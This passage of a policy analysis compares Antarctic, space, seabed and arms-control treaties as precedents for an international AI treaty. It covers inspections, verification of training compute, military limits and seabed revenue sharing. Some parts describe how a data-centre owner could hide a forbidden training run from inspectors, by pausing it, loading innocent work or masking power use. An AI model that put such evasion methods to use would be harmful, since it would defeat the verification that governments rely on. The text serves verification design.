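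UNCLOS gives the ISA a right to inspect installations used for seabed mining in the Area, but governments have not agreed on how it should do so. At the ISA's July 2026 session, the African Group wanted standards for inspections, reports and remote electronic monitoring in place before anyone applied to mine. China warned against expanding the list of standards required before applications. Remote monitoring is attractive because the machines would work several kilometres under water, far from the ISA's headquarters in Jamaica.

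The ISA has no mines to inspect yet, and it supervises exploration largely through contractors' annual reports. At the July session, the chair of its expert commission said that some contractors had answered questions about their obligations inadequately or not at all, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Nauruan and Tongan contractors linked to The Metals Company have gone to the Seabed Disputes Chamber over the ISA's procedure for handling possible breaches.

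| | Who inspects | Where | Warning | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Observers from Consultative Parties | All of Antarctica | Only the observers' names | About one inspection a year |
| Outer Space Treaty | Representatives of other parties | Celestial bodies, not orbit | Reasonable notice | None |
| Seabed Arms Control Treaty | Any party, at first by observation | Seabed beyond 12 miles | Consultation before inspection | No publicly known inspection |
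| UNCLOS Part XI | The ISA | Installations in the Area | Under negotiation | No mines yet |

### Who inspected under 33 treaties

Arms control offers many more examples. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database at Uppsala University to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They distinguish three types of inspector:

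- **Party-on-party inspectors** work for one state and inspect another, as in Antarctica.
- **Agreement-established inspectors** work for an organisation that the treaty creates. The Chemical Weapons Convention's organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, has about a hundred of them.
- **Delegated inspectors** come from an organisation that already exists.

In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used inspectors from an organisation 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an organisation 47.4 percent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two countries can manage visits to each other, but a large group would struggle to coordinate hundreds of visits. An organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. The researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate.

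The figures support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Slightly more than half of the multilateral cases did not use an organisation's inspectors, and the Antarctic Treaty has operated without them for over sixty years. The percentages also show what governments chose, which may not be what worked. And an AI treaty might begin as a deal between the United States and China, in which case the precedent favours letting them inspect each other.

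The study's findings on remote monitoring are more useful for AI. Inspectors from organisations used it at eight to nine times the rate of treaty parties inspecting each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps cameras and seals in nuclear facilities that governments have declared, and the organisation for the nuclear test ban has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. States also watch one another with satellites and other intelligence. The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with such surveillance and seven that forbid concealment. All of these clauses are in bilateral treaties, so a multilateral AI treaty that protected this kind of monitoring would be new.

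Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate that relies mainly on continuous data about electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any measurements companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a government asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been unwilling to demand an inspection of a country with a powerful protector.

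They see three weaknesses in their own analogy:

- **Dual use.** Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of testing for a substance.
- **Pay.** Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Companies would try to hire any good AI inspector. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits them to seven years.
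- **Speed.** The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need constant revision.

The contrast over dual use is slightly overstated, because OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary factories that handle chemicals with both civilian and military uses. A treaty could avoid much of the problem by limiting compute, which inspectors can measure without judging what a model might do. But the other two weaknesses would remain.

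### What an inspector could see in a data centre

Suppose an inspector with Antarctic-style rights enters a data centre whose owner says it contains 100,000 AI chips. The inspector could establish three things fairly quickly.

The first is the number of chips. If each rack holds 72, there should be about 1,400 racks. The inspector can count them, open a random sample and compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records.

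Inspectors can check the chip count against the site's electricity use. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips needs roughly 150 megawatts at full load. An owner who had declared only 50,000 chips would have to explain the other 75 megawatts.

A data centre's network layout suggests what it is used for. During training, chips must constantly exchange corrections to the weights, so engineers connect thousands of them with very fast links. A site that only answers users' questions can divide its chips into much smaller groups. This clue has become less reliable because reinforcement learning can use many small groups of chips to generate attempts at tasks while other chips update the weights.

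The inspector cannot tell from any of this what the chips are computing. A chip performs much the same multiplications whether it is training a frontier model, running one for customers or simulating the weather. Power use may show a regular pattern when thousands of chips train in step, but an owner could smooth it with batteries or disguise it with useless computation. The inspector needs records, software or weights to learn how large a model is, what data it uses or how many operations have gone into it. Walking through the building also reveals almost nothing about what the chips were computing a month earlier.

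### A run that lasts seven hours

Speed makes this much harder. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and suppose that the training program uses 40 percent of that capacity. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

If a strict treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, this site could reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.

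With 2,000 chips the same calculation gives 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be low, at one hundredth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The site with 100,000 chips would need 29 days to reach that threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose that inspectors spend one full day at the site each year, on a random date and without warning. The chance that the visit overlaps a single forbidden run is roughly the run's length in days plus one, divided by 365.

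| Forbidden run | Chips | Duration | Chance of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 | 7 hours | 0.4% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,000 | 14.5 days | 4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 29 days | 8% |

An inspector who arrived in the middle of a run would still have to recognise it. Advance notice would make detection harder. The 36 hours' notice that the American team gave in 2020 would be enough time for five complete runs of 10²⁴ FLOP at the larger site. An owner with a longer run under way could pause it. Developers regularly save copies of the weights in case a chip fails, so the owner could load innocent work for the inspectors and resume the run after they left.

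Occasional visits can therefore enforce a limit on something that persists, such as the number of chips at a site. At the speed assumed here, 2,000 chips working all year could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors who count the chips can calculate the most computation the site could devote to training in a year. If the treaty limits training runs, inspectors need continuous monitoring or records that the owner can't alter before they arrive.

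Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A permanent team at a data centre could watch chips arrive and leave in the same way, but watching shipments would not detect a trained model sent out over a network.

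### Checking the computation

Researchers have proposed several ways to find out what chips are doing. Some use products that companies already sell, but no treaty relies on any of them to limit AI training.

| Method | What it could show | State of readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Who holds the chips and roughly where | Optional location software exists; no international registry |
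| Power and network sensors | Whether chips are probably training, serving users or idle | Sensors are ordinary products; little testing against deliberate disguise |
| Signed reports from chips | Which software a chip is running | On sale to protect cloud customers; weak against an owner with physical access |
| Saved fingerprints and repeat training | What a past training run involved | Research on models far smaller than frontier ones |
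| Cryptographic proofs | That a computation followed the rules, without revealing it | Far too slow for frontier training |

**Location checks** use a signal's travel time to work out how far away a chip could be. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, because the signal has to go there and back. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software for checking location by the end of 2025. Location checks would help inspectors find smuggled or moved chips, but they would not show what the chips did, and they depend on the owner keeping the chips connected.

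**Signed reports**, which engineers call attestation, depend on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a processor. When the processor starts up, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with the key. A bank can use this record to check that a cloud company is not spying on its data. An inspector could use it to check that a chip was running an approved program that counted its own operations. But a government that wanted to cheat could take the equipment into a laboratory and try to extract the key. In 2025, academic researchers extracted such keys from common server processors by attaching cheap hardware to the memory. China would also have to trust keys made by American companies.

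**Repeat training** goes furthest towards answering the question. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out a version in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. This is a short string of characters that changes if any weight changes, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it.
2. The developer keeps the full weights from those moments, along with the training data and program.
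3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their saved fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which training run each fingerprint came from.
5. The inspectors repeat short stretches of that run. If they start from one saved set of weights and arrive at the next, the developer's account is probably true, and they can calculate the total compute from it.

With saved fingerprints, an occasional visit becomes much more useful. Suppose that an owner of 100,000 chips secretly used 2,000 of them, or 2 percent, for the two-week run above. If inspectors later check 150 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 2,000 is

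1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

Inspectors could detect a prohibited training run months later, provided that the chips still hold their fingerprints of it and the owner has not removed the chips that were used. Manufacturers would have to build in the recording and protect it from tampering, a problem that also affects signed reports. Repeating a calculation exactly is also hard, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. Inspectors would have to allow small differences without letting a cheat use them to hide a violation.

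The developer would publish a cryptographic proof that it had followed the rules, which anyone could check without repeating the training or seeing the model. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training itself, which rules it out for a run that already occupies 100,000 chips for a month.

These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. A hidden site with 2,000 chips would draw about three megawatts, as much as many ordinary industrial buildings. Chip sales records would help inspectors find it, since a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, but they are less useful for chips sold before tracking began. Informants may matter as much as equipment. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 and that defectors exposed the Soviet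 biological weapons programme. A treaty could protect AI employees who report violations, which requires no new technology.

### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Inspections of Antarctic stations reveal little that is secret, because governments must share their scientific results as far as is practicable and a station's generators and laboratories are of little use to a competitor. An inspector at an AI developer could learn valuable secrets about its training methods and network design, and might help someone copy the model's weights. The two-terabyte model described earlier would take less than half an hour to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

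Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of similar concerns about proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections.

Governments that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to inspections but kept the right to limit what inspectors see, under rules that negotiators called managed access. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer their concerns another way. The American law implementing the convention goes further. It lets an owner refuse entry until the government has a warrant, and it lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. An AI treaty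 with the same national security exception would be easy for an American president to evade, because frontier models are increasingly a matter of national security.

Managed access would work well for counting chips. The owner could cover the screens, keep phones and storage devices out of the building, and let the inspectors see only serial numbers, cables and power meters. A rival might learn something from the cabling, but probably little that former employees could not tell it. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to refuse all access to inspectors who are checking a limit on the number of chips.

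Checking a training run is different because inspectors need to test the developer's account against its actual weights and data. They could do this without removing the weights from the building. The developer and the inspectors could set up a small, sealed computer on site, with no outside connection, and use it to repeat parts of the run. It would report only whether the results matched. Fingerprints of the weights would prevent the developer from supplying a different model for the test.

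Nuclear experts worked on a similar device in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia wanted to confirm that a container held weapons material without revealing the design. It would measure the material behind an "information barrier" and show only a pass or a fail. Both sides had to be sure that it would not leak secrets or give a false pass. No treaty has put one into routine use. A sealed AI computer would be harder to trust because it is far more complicated. The two sides might have to use simple or older chips that both could take apart, which would limit how much training they could repeat.

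A second reply is that an international organisation could make its inspectors less likely to pass secrets to a rival government. It could employ people from countries without frontier developers, search them on the way out and ban them from working in the industry for some years afterwards. This would also make the job less attractive, and the pay is already a problem. American developers may soon get some experience with outsiders, once they hire the safety auditors that the White House wants. But they could not choose or sue an inspector protected by something like Article VIII, as they can an auditor.

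Even a secure inspection method works only if governments are willing to be inspected. Russia stopped American inspections under New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Yet *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) records that in January 2026 American officials inspected Russian, Chinese, Indian and Australian stations in Antarctica without notice. The Antarctic inspections most likely continued because neither Russia nor the United States had much to lose if the other looked around its stations. Governments would have more to lose from inspections of frontier data centres, as they do with missile bases. They would probably agree first to have their chips counted and their power use monitored, and would put off any access to training runs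 until they had tested the equipment together.

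## Military limits and dual-use technology

Inspectors can report a violation only if they can recognize one. Military violations are often hard to recognize because armed forces and scientists use much of the same equipment. The treaties on Antarctica, space and the seabed handle this problem differently, and the later two, on space and the seabed, do not ban certain activities that the United States in particular wanted to keep.

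### Where each treaty draws the line

The Antarctic Treaty has the broadest military ban. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", giving bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. It still allows military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose. Without that exception, few countries could have kept a station supplied in 1959, when navies and air forces did most of the transport. Air National Guard crews still fly ski-equipped aircraft for the US Antarctic programme.

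Article V of the Antarctic Treaty bans the disposal of radioactive waste and all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, which some American engineers of the time wanted to use to dig harbours. But it does not mention reactors, and the US Navy legally ran one at McMurdo, the largest American station, from 1962 to 1972.

The first paragraph of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, in the text published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, applies everywhere in space but bans only the placing of weapons of mass destruction. The second reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. According to Pobjie's *Outer Space, Military Uses of*, the negotiators deliberately left the empty space between celestial bodies out of the second paragraph. A state may therefore put a conventional missile in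 orbit but may not test a rifle on the Moon. An intercontinental nuclear missile falls outside the first paragraph's ban because it passes through space without entering orbit.

The ban on the ocean floor is narrower still. Article I of the Seabed Arms Control Treaty, or *Seabed Treaty* (1971), covers only weapons of mass destruction and structures "specifically designed for storing, testing or using such weapons". The parties also promise not to help or encourage others to place them there. The ban does not apply to the coastal state within its 12-mile coastal zone.

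FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* records that the Soviet draft of March 1969 would have banned every military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles. The ban would have covered the American sensors that listened for submarines, and the United States considered those sensors essential to its defence. It also argued that nobody could verify a total ban. The two governments agreed to ban only the weapons that neither much wanted to put there, which allowed the sensors to stay.

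### Two meanings of "peaceful"

In the Antarctic Treaty, "peaceful" plainly means non-military. In space law it can also mean "non-aggressive", a reading that allows any military activity the UN Charter allows.

The United States at first took "peaceful" to mean non-military. As Grunert recounts in *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?* (2021), six days after Sputnik's launch the American representative at the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed an inspection system to ensure that all launches were exclusively for peaceful and scientific purposes. The Eisenhower administration soon saw that this could rule out reconnaissance satellites, which promised valuable intelligence on the Soviet Union. In its 1959 space policy, it ordered a study to find the definition of "peaceful uses" that would best serve American interests. In December 1962, Senator Albert Gore Sr. told the UN that peaceful meant "non-aggressive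 and beneficial", and that space activities should be judged by whether they complied with the UN Charter, not by whether they were military. American policy has kept this view since.

The Soviet Union said that gathering intelligence by satellite was espionage and was illegal wherever a state did it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*. It dropped the complaint in 1963, after it had begun flying its own reconnaissance satellites.

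Pobjie sets out the legal arguments. Lawyers who favour the non-military reading point to the Antarctic Treaty, which used the same word eight years earlier, and to the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which contrasts peaceful with military uses. Their opponents rely on the negotiating record and on what states have done since, and most spacefaring countries take "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive. The wording also partly supports the opponents, because Article IV copies the Antarctic Treaty's list of bases, tests and manoeuvres but omits its general ban on measures of a military nature.

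Persoz (2023) objects that reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" leaves the principle with no content. This seems right for the Moon. Article III of the Outer Space Treaty already requires states to obey the UN Charter everywhere in space, so the negotiators would have had no reason to add "exclusively for peaceful purposes" for celestial bodies if the phrase required nothing more.

For a satellite in orbit the dispute matters less than one might expect, because the second paragraph of Article IV doesn't apply there. Reconnaissance from orbit is lawful on either reading. UNIDIR's *Common Security in Outer Space and International Law* likewise treats "passive" military reconnaissance and monitoring as compatible with peaceful use. The readings would diverge if a new treaty reserved orbit for peaceful purposes:

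| What an army's reconnaissance satellite does | If peaceful means non-military | If peaceful means non-aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs missile sites to check an arms control treaty | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Finds targets for use in self-defence | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Finds targets for an unlawful invasion | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A ban on all military satellites would have removed the best means of checking limits on nuclear missiles, because American and Soviet arms control treaties relied on satellites for verification from 1972. The *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space*, edited by Jakhu and Freeland (2022), notes in Rule 148 that parties to such treaties may not interfere with one another's monitoring satellites, to the extent that the treaties prohibit interference.

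The manual's experts also had to say what makes a space activity military. Under Rule 103, this depends on the actors, aims and effects "as appropriate". These criteria can easily conflict. An air force satellite that tracks hurricanes has a military operator but a civilian aim, while a company that sells pictures of a battlefield is a civilian operator whose work has a military effect.

### Antennas at the bottom of the world

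Much of the recent dispute about Antarctica concerns equipment that improves satellite navigation. A reference station is a receiver whose position the operator knows precisely. It measures its distance from each satellite and compares this with the expected distance. The difference shows how far the satellite's clock or predicted orbit has drifted, and the operator sends out a correction that makes navigation more accurate for both phones and guided missiles.

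Four Chinese stations in Antarctica can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS, according to a 2022 Pentagon report cited by The Soufan Center (2026). The Pentagon judged that China's dual-use facilities and research on the continent were probably intended, at least in part, to strengthen its armed forces. China's fifth station, Qinling, which American inspectors saw under construction in 2020, has also raised suspicion. China planned to equip it with satellite antennas that could be used for research, military and intelligence work, according to Funaiole's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station*. A satellite in a low polar orbit passes near the South Pole 14 or 15 times a day, so an antenna in the far south can collect its data much more often than one in Shanghai. Analysts have similar worries about the telescopes at China's Kunlun station,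 because a telescope that searches for faint objects can also track satellites.

China's foreign ministry has replied that Qinling complies with the international rules for Antarctica and will add to scientific knowledge. China can also point to other governments' equipment on the continent. Russia has reference stations there for its own navigation system, Europe has one at Norway's Troll station, and an antenna at McMurdo has received data from American military weather satellites. If a reference station counts as a measure of a military nature, several governments are breaking the treaty.

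In a more serious accusation, Alexander Gray, a former White House official, told the newsletter China Decoded that the US administration believed China was militarising some bases and had undeclared soldiers there, and probably intelligence officers too. He offered no evidence. Undeclared soldiers would breach the treaty even if they did only scientific work, because it requires advance notice of military personnel. The notice rule is therefore easier to apply than the ban on military measures, at least if inspectors can establish who employs the people they meet.

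Press and McGee report that some academics and think tanks consider the inspection system unable to detect dual-use technology or covert militarisation, but they do not take sides. The critics are probably right about reference stations, because an inspector can find the antenna, the receiver and the clock without learning whether a missile will use the corrections. Inspections still have some value, since nobody has found a weapons store or a fortified base on the continent in more than sixty years of visits.

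### Missiles, debris and a suspected bomb

Four countries have destroyed satellites of their own with missiles launched from the Earth's surface. Pobjie lists the tests, and each government had an explanation:

| Country | Year | Trackable debris | The government's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2007 | Several thousand pieces | The test was not aimed at any country |
| United States | 2008 | More than 400 pieces | The satellite was falling with toxic fuel on board |
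| India | 2019 | About as much as in 2008 | At that low altitude the debris would fall within weeks |
| Russia | 2021 | More than a thousand pieces | The debris did not endanger other spacecraft |

The Russian explanation is hard to accept, because the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. Even so, none of the tests broke Article IV, because the missiles carried no weapons of mass destruction and the targets were in orbit, not on a celestial body. Article IX requires a state to consult others before an activity that could cause harmful interference, so Russia's failure to announce its test was at least legally doubtful, though lawyers disagree about how much the article requires.

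In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on states to commit not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The vote was 155 to 9, with Russia and China against and India abstaining. The resolution is not binding, but it sensibly targets tests rather than the missiles themselves, which would be very difficult to ban. The United States destroyed a satellite in 2008 with a missile-defence interceptor whose software had been altered for the purpose, and any navy that has such interceptors has a possible anti-satellite weapon. A destructive test, however, leaves debris that other countries can track for themselves.

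In February 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear device for use against other satellites, but had not deployed one. A nuclear explosion in orbit would destroy nearby spacecraft and fill the Earth's magnetic field with charged particles that would damage others for months. An American nuclear test in 1962 accidentally damaged several satellites this way.

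President Putin replied that Russia had always been categorically against placing nuclear weapons in space. American officials pointed to Cosmos 2553, a satellite launched in February 2022 into an unusual, high-radiation orbit. Russia said it was testing equipment under those conditions. The Americans answered that the radiation there was too low for the kind of accelerated testing Russia described.

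In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution affirming the duty in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. It also urged states not to develop weapons specifically designed for that purpose. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador called the text a cynical ploy and argued that the Council should ban all weapons from space. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to that effect, but it did not get enough votes.

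The resolution would have closed a gap in Article IV, which bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not building one on the ground. Russia's reply has some merit, because conventional weapons in orbit remain legal, but it was a poor reason to veto a reaffirmation of a duty that Russia says it accepts. States have no right to inspect a suspicious satellite, so the dispute rests on intelligence that the United States has mostly kept secret. Governments have shown little interest in new rules. Just Security's *In the Woomera Manual, International Law Meets Military Space Activities* notes that no new multilateral space treaty has taken effect in four decades.

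### Place, object, purpose and act

These provisions regulate four kinds of thing, and some regulate two at once. The first paragraph of Article IV, for example, bans certain objects from a certain place.

| What the rule regulates | Treaty example | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Place | No military bases on the Moon | No military work in listed data centres |
| Object | No nuclear weapons in orbit | No models with specified dangerous abilities |
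| Purpose | Antarctica for peaceful purposes only | Frontier AI for peaceful purposes only |
| Act | No nuclear explosions in Antarctica | No AI attacks on power stations |

Banning an activity in a particular place works when the activity cannot move elsewhere. A cloud company's data centre may serve a hospital and an army in the same hour, and if a treaty barred the army from that data centre, the army could rent chips in another. The Antarctic rules would suit a safety research laboratory run jointly by several governments. The parties could forbid military work there and require notice of any military staff, but they could not control what a government did with the results at home.

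A rule limiting AI to peaceful purposes would revive the argument over what "peaceful" means. If it means non-military, an army couldn't use a frontier model even to translate a repair manual, and few governments would sign. If it means non-aggressive, an army could use the model to choose bombing targets as long as it was acting in self-defence, and nearly every government at war claims to be acting in self-defence.

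The Chemical Weapons Convention makes purpose easier to observe by allowing toxic chemicals for permitted purposes only if their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make ink or mustard gas. A pen maker may keep some, but inspectors would question a stock a hundred times larger than its ink required. The amount of compute used in a training run doesn't reveal its purpose in the same way, because a company can always justify a very large run by saying that it hopes to sell a better general model, and this will usually be true.

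Rules that restrict a technology by its purpose are also weak without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention allows dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes but, as Wasil and colleagues point out, relies on states to report on themselves. Those reports did not reveal the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### One model, two names

An object rule avoids questions about motive, which makes it very attractive for nuclear warheads. AI models are harder to classify. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

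Suppose a treaty prohibited models that can break into the control systems of power stations, and the model underlying Mythos and Fable could do so. If the treaty banned the underlying model, Fable would be illegal too, and its customers would lose a product they mostly use for ordinary work. If the treaty banned only the version with fewer safeguards, the developer could comply by adding some, but could remove them whenever its government asked. The treaty could instead allow only approved organisations to use Mythos. That may well be the best policy, but it regulates customers and their purposes, so it brings back the questions that an object rule was supposed to avoid.

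Checking would also be difficult. Inspectors could compare fingerprints of the weights, as in the scheme for repeating training runs, but the weights on both servers may be identical if a safeguard is a separate program that screens requests. Inspectors would also learn little from the work itself, because a power company looking for weaknesses in its own network takes nearly all the steps an attacker would take before an attack.

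The Outer Space Treaty does not define "weapon of mass destruction", so it leaves open whether a model could itself be one. In 1948 a UN commission defined such weapons as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. One might argue that the last category covers a model in orbit that could design a pandemic virus. Governments that want computers in orbit would certainly give the obvious reply that the virus would be the weapon and the model only a means of designing it.

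*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Critics of the analogy often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be worth making even when it shows that a policy will not transfer. Here it shows that a treaty cannot rely on a list of forbidden models the way Article IV relies on a list of forbidden weapons.

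### Bans that outsiders could check

According to FAS, the United States made a practical argument for a narrow ban during the seabed talks. It argued that any structure that could handle nuclear weapons would be large and elaborate, and that installing it would be hard to hide. A violator would also need several, because one or two weapons would not be worth the trouble.

A frontier training run meets the first two conditions reasonably well, since it needs a large building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. It fails the third because a violator needs only one successful run, after which it can copy the weights to as many machines as it likes. A verification system that would have been adequate for the seabed could therefore miss the only violation that mattered.

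Limits are easiest to verify when they apply regardless of purpose. The Antarctic Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, so observers who detected one would not have to determine whether it was for a peaceful purpose, such as digging a harbour. A cap on training compute could work the same way if it applied equally to armies, universities and companies. Inspectors would then only need to establish how much compute had been used. The difficulty is political, because armed forces would have to open their data centres to inspectors. If the treaty exempted military data centres, a government could evade the cap by moving a prohibited training run to one.

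Bans on particular attacks can be checked in another way, because the victims notice the effects. If AI agents shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital will know. A treaty could list protected targets, such as hospitals, power grids and the systems that control nuclear weapons, and forbid attacks on them by any means, whether the attacker used Fable, Mythos or a team of people. Investigators would still have to show who was responsible, and the rule could be enforced only after an attack.

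A ban on testing AI weapons would be less useful than the ban on destroying satellites. An army can watch a rival's drone exercise by satellite, but the pictures won't show whether people or software chose the targets. Developers can test a cyberweapon entirely on a simulated network, leaving nothing for outsiders to find.

### Whether armed forces would accept any of this

Armed forces want AI far more than they wanted military bases in Antarctica. A base there would have been expensive, hard to supply and far from any likely war. Frontier AI can already help with intelligence, planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

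The history of the treaties supports this objection. The superpowers mostly gave up options for which they had a better substitute. American planners had considered putting missiles in silos on the ocean floor, but the navy already had missile submarines, which could move and were harder to find. Lodge offered to demilitarise space in 1957, but the US government retreated once it understood how useful reconnaissance satellites would be. It protected its seabed sensors for the same reason.

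The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated 2,692 American and Soviet missiles, many of them already deployed. But missiles are separate objects with no civilian customers, and each side could watch the other destroy them. Restraint also needs a shared interest. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons out of other hands. They doubt that AI limits will have a similar basis until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

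The objection is therefore strong against a general ban on military AI, but weaker against bans on uses for which armed forces have a good alternative. One such use is deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, which a person can do. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control that decision. Inspections of command centres, even if allowed, could not verify compliance, because software can change overnight. But each government has its own reason to comply, since a launch caused by a faulty model would invite retaliation.

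## Sharing revenue

Inspections and arms limits restrict what states may do. The seabed regime also requires its members to share revenue from mining. The Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty have no such requirement.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", but it does not define a benefit or fix anyone's share, and no institution collects one. In 1996 the UN General Assembly declared that states were free to decide all aspects of their cooperation in space. A government can therefore claim to comply by publishing satellite pictures of storms. Satellite companies have earned hundreds of billions of dollars since 1967 without owing other countries anything under Article I.

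Article 140 of UNCLOS requires the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to "provide for the equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits" from the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The ISA must give particular consideration to developing states and to peoples without full independence. The other benefits include training and scientific knowledge. Article 140 leaves the amount and method of sharing to the ISA, whose Assembly must approve the rules. The Assembly has not approved any yet. The ISA has not shared any seabed revenue because nobody has mined the Area commercially.

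### From the royalty to the remainder

The most detailed account of how sharing might work is the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, also called Technical Study 31. Its lead authors were the economist Dale Squires and Michael Lodge, then the head of the ISA. Money from a mine would pass through five stages:

1. The contractor pays a royalty. Governments have not agreed on the rate, but a financial model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built for the ISA charges 2 percent of the metals' value for the first five years of production and 6 percent after that.
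2. The ISA covers its administrative costs. These were about $10 million a year in 2021 and will rise once it has mines to inspect.
3. The ISA may give money to the Enterprise, its own mining arm. The 1994 agreement ended the members' duty to finance a mine for the Enterprise, so the study assumes that it will receive nothing.
4. The ISA sets aside compensation for developing countries that mine the same metals on land, if seabed mining seriously reduces their export earnings. The Council decides how much.
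5. Member states share the remainder, either directly or through a fund.

Compensation is the hardest of these to predict. A copper exporter would have to show that seabed mining, rather than a recession or a new mine on land, had caused its losses. UNCLOS provides for an Economic Planning Commission to advise on such claims, but the Council did not pass a draft decision to set it up.

The study also suggests repaying members what they have spent on the ISA, which came to $144 million between 1998 and 2020. Otherwise, a country could join when royalties started and share in them without having helped to fund it. Repayment seems fair to the early members, but it would delay payments to everyone else, and UNCLOS does not mention it.

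### A formula that favours poorer states

The study's basic formula starts from population, on the principle that everyone has an equal claim to the common heritage, and then adjusts for income:

Sᵢ = Pᵢ × (Ȳ/Yᵢ)^η ÷ Σⱼ [Pⱼ × (Ȳ/Yⱼ)^η]

Sᵢ is country i's share of the money and Pᵢ is its share of the member states' total population. Yᵢ is its gross national income per person, and Ȳ is the average of Yᵢ across the members. The sum runs over every member j, so the shares add up to one. The exponent η (eta) determines how strongly the formula favours poorer countries, and income makes no difference if η is zero.

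Suppose that three countries share $100 million and that Ȳ is $20,000:

| Country | Population | Income per person | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | $2,000 | $10.0m | $43.0m | $80.3m |
| B | 60 million | $10,000 | $60.0m | $51.6m | $19.3m |
| C | 30 million | $48,000 | $30.0m | $5.4m | $0.4m |

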